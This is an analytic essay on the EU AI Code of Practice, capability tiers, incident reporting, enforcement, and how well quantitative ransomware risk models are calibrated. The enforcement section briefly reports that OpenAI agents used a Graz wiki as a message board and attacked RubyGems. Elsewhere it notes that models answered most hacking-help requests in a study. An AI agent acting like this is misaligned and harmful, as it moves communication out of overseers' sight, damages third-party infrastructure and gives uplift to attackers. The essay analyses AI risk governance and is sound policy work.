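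The Framework must also outline which safeguards the company would need at each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The company doesn't have to estimate the probability of harm.

The company must then justify its claim that the tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Samwald and colleagues don't prescribe how to add up the risks.

Every judgment has to include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the tests, the assessment is wrong, or the safeguards fail. To gauge how wrong the assessment might be, the company can consider how accurate similar assessments have been. The margin has to be "appropriate", but the Code sets no minimum size.

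If the company judges the risks acceptable, it may proceed with further development or release. If not, it must first add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. On paper, this is stricter than most of the company frameworks that SaferAI graded in 2025, but the company still decides whether the condition for stopping has been met.

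### After release

Signatories must keep collecting evidence once a model is on the market, for example from usage logs, user feedback and known malware. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

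The Code sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved, which may never happen for ransomware attacks in which AI's role stays hidden.

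These reports are lagging indicators, and the Code links them to the original risk assessment. If an incident or near miss seriously undermines the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the company must revise its Model Report, which describes one model's risks and safeguards to the EU's AI Office. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the Model Report at least every six months.

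### How much of the indicator scheme is in the Code?

Most parts of the scheme that Campos and colleagues proposed have a counterpart:

| Indicator scheme | Counterpart in the Code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| KRI threshold | Measurable capability tier | The company doesn't have to derive it from a risk estimate |
| KCI threshold | Safeguards for each tier, tests of safeguards and a security goal | No minimum share of attacks that safeguards must stop |
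| Risk tolerance | Acceptance criteria | No maximum probability or amount of harm |
| Risk model | Pathways from the model to harm | Numbers are optional |
| Monitoring of indicators | Monitoring after release and incident reports | No numerical alarm levels |

The Code sets its clearest minimum for security against theft. Signatories must plan for threats from at least two sources: insiders, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. This is close to the attacker level that SaferAI assigned to ransomware gangs. It also resembles security level 3, which the fictional example paired with a 60% Cybench score. The security requirement doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

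The Model Report comes close to the pairing of tolerance, KRI and KCI. In it, a company must compare the risk under existing safeguards with the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. If the company reports yearly risks of 1% and 5%, the AI Office can calculate that the safeguards must be stopping about 80% of attacks, and can ask for evidence. The AI Office can't make this calculation if the company reports the risks only as "moderate" and "high".

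A developer could therefore comply without setting a numerical risk tolerance. The Code allows it to define its tiers by capability alone, estimate the risk in words and choose its own safety margin. It still has to explain why a model below a certain tier poses an acceptable risk, which an ordinary capability threshold doesn't require. How much this requirement adds depends on how vague an explanation the AI Office will accept.

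Benchmark scores have a more direct effect on whether a company needs outside evaluations. It can go without them for a given risk if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on any relevant benchmark. The benchmarks must be state of the art, which should rule out saturated ones.

### A hypothetical cyber tier

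METR based a template for company frameworks on an earlier draft of the Code. The template's example of an unacceptable cyber tier begins with an AI model that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. To use a tier like this, a company needs a test that shows whether a model has reached it.

Suppose a company builds a simulated corporate network with active defenders. A model reaches the tier if it takes over the network in at least half of its attempts. The current model fails every time, so the company has the unreached tier it needs. The company predicts that a model will reach the tier in 9 to 18 months, and plans to offer that model's hacking abilities only to vetted customers and to filter everyone else's requests.

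Evaluators give each new model ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a company that waits for five successes will miss a model that succeeds half the time in the long run in 38% of such tests. If the company acts at three successes, it will catch such a model about 95% of the time. The margin between three and five allows only for chance, and the company would need a wider one to allow for testers who are less skilled than criminals, or for better tools that appear after release.

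For the estimate, the company could rate a major attack as "unlikely" with "high" impact once its safeguards are in place, and explain why it accepts this risk. It could also set a tolerance of a 1% chance per year of an attack costing more than €500 million. If its risk model gives a 5% chance for a model at the tier, safeguards must stop 80% of attacks to meet the tolerance.

Both versions appear to satisfy the Code, but they can lead to different decisions. If a red team finds that the safeguards stop only 60% of attacks, the remaining risk is 2% a year. The company with the numerical tolerance has exceeded its own limit and must act. The other company could still call a 2% risk "unlikely" and leave its decision unchanged.

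### Should developers or officials set the limits?

According to CSET, companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, but because they define the tiers in advance, they can't adjust that level just before a release. However, a company can finalise its first Framework as late as two weeks before release, and can revise it later if it records what changed and why. The AI Office receives every version unredacted, so it should be able to find out if a company loosens a tier.

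*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), published a month before the final Code, discusses who should make this choice. It reports on a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Its authors include researchers behind several of the proposals described earlier, so their preference for numbers is not independent support for those proposals.

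The report gives two main reasons to rely on companies. Companies have much of the technical expertise and are closest to the models. The field is also immature, and different approaches let people experiment before regulators settle on one. A company that works within a risk budget can choose the cheapest combination of safeguards that keeps it within that budget, which rewards inventing better safeguards. A regulator could instead require particular safeguards at each tier. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better for protecting model weights, or where regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

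However, letting companies choose their safeguards is no reason to let them choose the risk limit, because a risk budget works just as well if a government sets the total. Caputo and colleagues want governments and public deliberation to decide how much risk society accepts, because competition tempts companies to cut corners, especially on the most capable and dangerous models. Nobody can add up the companies' risks, either, while each company describes them in its own way. Participants agreed that the current division of roles was probably not the best one.

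The report recommends numerical tiers wherever modelling is possible, scenario-based tiers where the error would be too large, and capability-based tiers only if scenarios don't work either. The Code reverses this order for its four specified risks by requiring capability tiers and making risk estimates an optional addition.

Cybersecurity is the report's main candidate for quantified risk tolerances because it has a baseline from before AI and an established system for reporting incidents. Small harms will also probably appear before large ones, because attackers will use AI on weak systems first. Incident reports seem less useful than this suggests, since they seldom establish what AI contributed. Still, if the EU wanted to try an official limit on one risk, cyber offence would be the sensible place to start. Officials would also have to check the companies' estimates.

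In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes a more modest change, a public taxonomy of the choices companies make when they assess safety. Companies now decide for themselves what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. The taxonomy would make the choices visible without telling companies how to make them. This would help the AI Office compare companies even if nobody could agree on a numerical limit, but a company could still openly choose a lax one.

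Some frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office said that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This would limit the gradual increase in risk that such clauses can cause.

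### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Companies have another year for models that were on the market before August 2025 (AI, Data & Analytics Network, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission can now test models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small will probably have to rely heavily on the companies' own risk models.

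The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under the AI Act. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 companies received requests. Most had not yet been in informal contact with the Office, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

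The first public test of incident reporting involved OpenAI. On 5 September the company confirmed that its AI agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Cornelißen cites a news report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the matter for weeks. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported on time. The deadline would also depend on whether the event counted as a serious incident and, if so, which kind.

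On 11 September, researchers published details of an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The same day, a Commission spokesman said AI companies needed "to get their house in order" and warned that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Before ordering a recall, the Commission normally holds talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. By 11 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

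Guidance has focused on how companies organise their work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who must oversee, manage, monitor and check systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. Under the part of the Code it explains, a large company can meet the requirement by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. This could lead the company to estimate risk more honestly, but it doesn't determine how much risk the company may accept.

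The public will see little of the resulting estimates. Companies give the AI Office their full Model Reports, but they need to publish only summaries, and only when doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories may rely on international standards that cover the same topics as the Code. A standard that assigned percentages to words such as "unlikely" would let the Office compare companies' estimates, even if each company chose its own limit.

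## How well calibrated are the indicators?

A forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster predicted. For example, about a fifth of the attacks given a 20% chance of success should succeed. Nobody knows whether the cyber risk models are well calibrated, because SaferAI has not yet checked them against records of real incidents.

The calculation has two steps that need separate tests. The first uses a benchmark score to estimate a risk factor, such as a gang's chance of breaking into a firm. To test it, researchers must compare similar attackers with and without an AI model whose score they know. The second uses the risk factors to estimate yearly harm, and testing it takes several years of consistent records of attacks, successes and losses. A correct total doesn't prove that the factors are right. If an analyst estimates twice the actual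 number of attempts and half the actual chance of success, the errors cancel, but a developer who uses those factors to decide which safeguard to strengthen may choose the wrong one.

### From a score to a risk factor

Uplift studies are the most direct test of the first link. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such studies begin, so nobody can adjust them afterwards. They expect these studies to provide the least noisy real-world evidence available, although it isn't always obvious how to test a prediction about criminals in an experiment.

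Testing these predictions would be expensive because the effects are small. SaferAI's LLM estimator predicted that late-2025 AI would raise a ransomware gang's chance of getting into a small firm from 60% to 66%. A trial would need about 1,000 attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the rise to 77% predicted for an AI model that saturates the benchmark would take about 110 per group. A trial with a few dozen participants could cast doubt on a claim that AI transforms such attacks, but it couldn't distinguish a 66% success rate from the 60% baseline.

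The risk models may also use the wrong score. They put late-2025 AI at 12.5% on BountyBench, the best result for detecting flaws. *BountyBench* (2025) also reports best results of 67.5% for exploiting flaws and 90% for patching them. In the small-firm scenario, gangs mostly break in through publicly known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, so the exploitation score seems more relevant. Using it would have put late-2025 AI much closer to saturation and probably raised the estimated risk.

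Human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to the attack, or that its five selected tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty, but neither explanation would establish whether the estimates were accurate.

### What the checks have covered

The reviewer caught three errors planted among twelve baseline estimates, but knew to look for errors, and each planted value was off by at least 20 percentage points. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process "works as planned", but one reviewer and three errors are weak evidence for that. They print the reviewer's comments only on the falsified estimates, so readers can't tell how many genuine estimates the reviewer also disputed.

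One of the planted errors, in the estimated chance of running malicious code on a victim's computers, shows how little the evidence constrained the estimates. Both the genuine and the false version cited a security company's report that 6% of its alerts involved suspicious scripts. The estimate was 50% in the genuine version, which took the figure as a sign that security tools can catch such code, and 85% in the false version, which took it as a sign that they rarely do. The reviewer suggested about 60%, which by itself would raise the baseline damage by a fifth.

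Another weakness of reviewing a finished model, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge, is that reviewers who see a number first may stay close to it. Having several experts build the baseline separately and then compare their versions would reduce this problem but take more work.

Where human experts and language models agree, their agreement is also limited evidence that the estimates are accurate. Both received the same scenarios, baseline figures and benchmark tasks, so a mistake in any of these could push both sets of estimates in the same direction.

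### How a modest error grows

The baseline for ransomware attacks on small firms multiplies nine probabilities:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

Suppose each true probability is a tenth higher than its estimate, so that 60% should be 66% and 50% should be 55%. No single error would look serious to a reviewer, but the chance of a successful attack would be 15% instead of 6.4%. If each true probability were a tenth lower than its estimate, the chance would be 2.5%.

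If the estimates of the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack were also off by as much, the baseline of $102 million a year could be as high as $320 million or as low as $29 million. If the twelve errors were independent, many would cancel out, and the total would typically be wrong by a factor of only about 1.4. So the accuracy of the total depends heavily on whether the errors have a common cause, such as underestimating small firms' defences.

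### Assumptions that can bias the result

Multiplying averages also assumes that the risk factors are unrelated. Suppose half of all gangs make 300 attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time, while the other half make 100 attempts and succeed 2.8% of the time. Multiplying the average number of attempts (200) by the average success rate (6.4%) gives 12.8 successes per gang a year. The actual average is 16.4, because the gangs that make more attempts also succeed more often. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such relationships, including the likelihood that a higher success rate would attract more gangs.

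The risk models also treat each step as a complete success or a complete failure. In the small-firm model, a gang that does everything except encrypt the files counts as a failure. With the baseline figures, this happens in about 32 attacks a year, compared with 128 full successes. The gang already has the victim's files and can threaten to publish them, but the calculation includes no damage from these attacks.

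The experts probably also underestimated the damage from rare disasters. They gave ranges for average damage, and people find it hard to allow for extreme events when estimating an average. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 spread through a shared supplier and cost $1 billion. With 128 successes a year, this would happen about once every eight years, so an expert might never have seen it. It would still add $128 million to expected yearly damage, more than doubling the baseline.

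Much of the baseline's data was already two or three years old in 2025, and Murray and colleagues give examples of how quickly cybercrime changes. The average payment to affiliates of LockBit, once the leading ransomware supplier, fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025. But criminals now use AI, so if an analyst updated the baseline with 2026 crime figures and then added AI uplift, the calculation would count some of AI's effect twice.

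Those errors can differ from one scenario to another, but tests that understate an AI model's ability affect all nine scenarios at once, because all nine rely on the same two benchmarks. Nine reassuring results may therefore give a regulator no more evidence than one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a given indicator is too low for this reason. The chance that all nine are too low would be about one in two million if the indicators were independent, but it is one in five when they share a cause.

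### A prediction about double extortion

Murray and colleagues make one prediction that security companies tracking criminal groups could check. In one of their ransomware models, each gang carries out substantially more double-extortion attacks, in which it both steals and encrypts files, once AI models saturate BountyBench. They expect the increase to be large enough for those companies to notice.

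For small firms, the LLM estimator's most likely value rises from 200 attempts per gang without AI to 250 at saturation, while the human experts' final median was 400. Security companies would probably notice the doubling that the experts' figure implies, but could easily miss the LLM estimator's 25% rise.

It is also hard to tell whether the condition has been met. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* database lists only ten AI agents and has results for 28% of possible agent-task pairs. Saturation may also mean different things for different scores, since agents could already patch 90% of the flaws in 2025.

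The outcome is no easier to measure. Murray and colleagues found figures from about 30% to 96% for the share of ransomware attacks that involve stolen data or a second form of extortion. They chose 40% for double extortion. If they had used the 83% reported by one security company, their estimate of about ten gangs would have roughly doubled. A researcher who switched sources could therefore find a large increase in double extortion even if the actual rate had not changed.

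Criminals may also change tactics. The Clop group, once known for double extortion, now often steals files without encrypting them. If other gangs did the same, double extortion could fall even as AI helped them extort more firms. Counting all extortion attempts, with or without encryption, would be a better test.

### What the loss figures can show

Murray and colleagues accept that outcomes could count against their approach. If a risk model predicts ten times the baseline damage and consistent yearly records show no change, they would consider this significant evidence against the model. But many of their actual predictions are too small to stand out from ordinary changes in crime. The predictions below come from the LLM estimator's most likely values for attacks on small firms:

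| Quantity | Predicted with late-2025 AI | Predicted with saturating AI | A recent change in crime data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | +20% | +80% | Active ransomware groups rose 40% from 2023 to 2024 |
| Attempts per gang | +8% | +25% | No consistent count |
| Victim's recovery cost | +8% | +17% | Average across firms of all sizes fell 46% from 2024 to 2025 |

The crime data in the table correspond only roughly to what the model predicts. "Active groups" are mostly suppliers of ransomware, while the model counts the gangs that use it. Part of the rise in active groups also followed a 2024 police operation against LockBit, which scattered its business among competitors, so attributing the whole rise to AI would overstate AI's effect.

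The recovery costs come from surveys by the security company Sophos, which asked firms about their most significant attack. Average recovery costs rose by about half from 2023 to 2024, then fell by almost half. An 8% increase caused by AI would not be visible among swings this large. The average ransom payment Sophos reported was just as volatile, rising 2.6-fold in one year and halving in the next.

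Counts of attempts vary even more, because sources define an attempt differently. Murray and colleagues cite a count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which probably includes individual phishing emails or automated scans. Their own model has ten gangs making 2,000 attempts a year, where an attempt means trying to exploit a flaw in a particular firm's system.

Even a large increase in attacks in this one scenario would barely affect the global total of ransomware attacks. The human experts' final medians implied six times as many attempts at saturation, which would add about 640 successful attacks a year at the baseline success rate. Another source counted roughly 2,500 ransomware attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2025. At that pace there would be about 10,000 a year, so the additional attacks would raise the total by about 6%.

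Better defences can completely hide AI's effect on attacks. If AI raised the success rate from 6.4% to 9.6% while new security tools stopped a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the rate would return to 6.4%, and an analyst might conclude that AI had made no difference. The risk models hold defences constant, so a flat crime rate doesn't refute them unless someone also measures how much defences improved.

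Changes in reporting can make crime appear higher or lower than it is. Some victims hide attacks to protect their reputation, and a new law requiring them to report could cause a sudden rise in recorded crime. AI models also improve while analysts gather the data, which makes it hard to link a change in crime to a particular level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues suggest tracking the best open models separately from the best closed ones, because criminals can use them in different ways.

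Security companies might learn more by comparing steps within the same attacks. For late-2025 AI, the estimator predicted that the success rate for gaining administrator rights would rise from 70% to 76%, while the rate for collecting files would stay at about 90%. If gangs improved equally at both steps, weaker defences or more skilled gangs would be a more likely explanation than AI. A company that responds to thousands of break-ins could compare these rates without knowing the total cost of cybercrime.

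### When ability does not lead to more attacks

Phishing had the largest estimated increase of the nine scenarios, but early crime data showed little sign of one. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) reports that the FBI found no notable rise in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names.

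If losing free domain names reduced phishing so much, writing the emails was probably not what held criminals back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also mention research suggesting that some scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a benchmark of fluent writing would measure the wrong skill.

This doesn't contradict the experiment described earlier, in which 54% of people clicked on AI-written emails and 12% on traditional ones, because the experiment measured how well each email worked, while the crime data counted attacks. Adoption may also have been slow in 2023, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge, and AI models then were far weaker than today's.

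They argue more broadly that a benchmark measures only some of what determines how often an attack will happen, and nothing about how much harm it will do. Criminals adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack more victims at once, is easy to use or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers.

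Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 realistic requests for help with small hacking tasks and gave them to three AI models from 2024. The models answered at least 90% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate, because the help sped up familiar techniques and still required some skill to use. No outcome data supports this judgment either, so it may be no better calibrated than an estimate based on the benchmark alone. The judgment applied to chat assistants, and the two warned that tools that automate parts of a ransomware attack could be much more dangerous.

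SaferAI's risk models address much of this criticism by estimating the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage separately. (Swanda co-wrote the cyber paper.) But the models still assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. If only 30% of gangs did, the uplift from existing gangs would be about 30% of the estimate. A survey of how many gangs use AI, and for what, might improve the forecast more than another hacking benchmark.

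Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. They agree that their list of factors is incomplete but reply that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities. Both positions seem reasonable, because a test can be worth running as an early warning even if nobody can convert its score into dollars.

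### Would direct estimates be better?

The forum commenter who wanted experts to estimate yearly damage directly worried mainly about what the risk models leave out. For example, firms may use AI to find and fix their own flaws, or a government may step in when losses become intolerable, and either could change the estimate enormously. The commenter thought experts should use the answers to narrow questions to inform their judgment of the total, rather than calculate the total by multiplying those answers.

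SaferAI cited a textbook on expert judgment and three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers. It conceded that the studies are old and may not apply to AI. It also argued that experts who estimate a total may each imagine a different scenario, whereas narrow questions make it easier to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. But it accepted that averaging estimates based on different scenarios might give a better result. SaferAI's current models also assume an unchanging world, which it said is probably their greatest weakness.

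Multiplying twelve estimates that are each typically off by a factor of 1.5 gives a result that is typically off by a factor of about four, if the errors are independent. Experts who could estimate total damage directly to within a factor of three would do better. If the twelve errors were all in the same direction, the product would be much further off.

Nobody has tested on AI risk whether direct forecasts are more accurate than forecasts a model builds from estimated factors. In one possible test, one panel would forecast next year's ransomware payments directly, and another would estimate the factors for a model to combine. Both forecasts would then be compared with published figures for that year's payments. A single year would settle little, but neither panel could influence the result.

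### The nuclear precedent

SaferAI's main precedent is WASH-1400, a 1975 study of reactor safety by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Regulators had argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to show that such accidents were sufficiently unlikely. One adviser asked whether they should dare to begin before they really knew how.

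Critics attacked WASH-1400, and the Commission partially rejected it in January 1979. A review group had concluded that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, though the group couldn't say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with small equipment failures and operator mistakes. WASH-1400 had found that such events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that had worried regulators.

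The study's probabilities are harder to judge. It estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores. If the estimate were right and every melt were independent, the chance of five or more melts would be about 0.4%. But one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, so they were not independent. If we count accidents instead of cores, the chance of three or more is about 8%. The comparison is also rough because the study examined two American reactors, not Soviet or Japanese ones.

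This history supports using early risk models to find neglected dangers more than it supports trusting their estimates of total risk. Even this much evidence took decades to collect, and engineers could test pumps and valves, whereas cybersecurity experts have to account for attackers who look for ways around a safety system.

Ransomware attacks happen often, which is a different advantage. The small-firm baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year, and chance alone would usually change that number by only about 9% from year to year. With reliable counts, researchers could detect a doubling within a year, though they would still have to work out how much of it was due to AI. For sabotage of a large electricity company, they might have to wait as long as the nuclear industry did.
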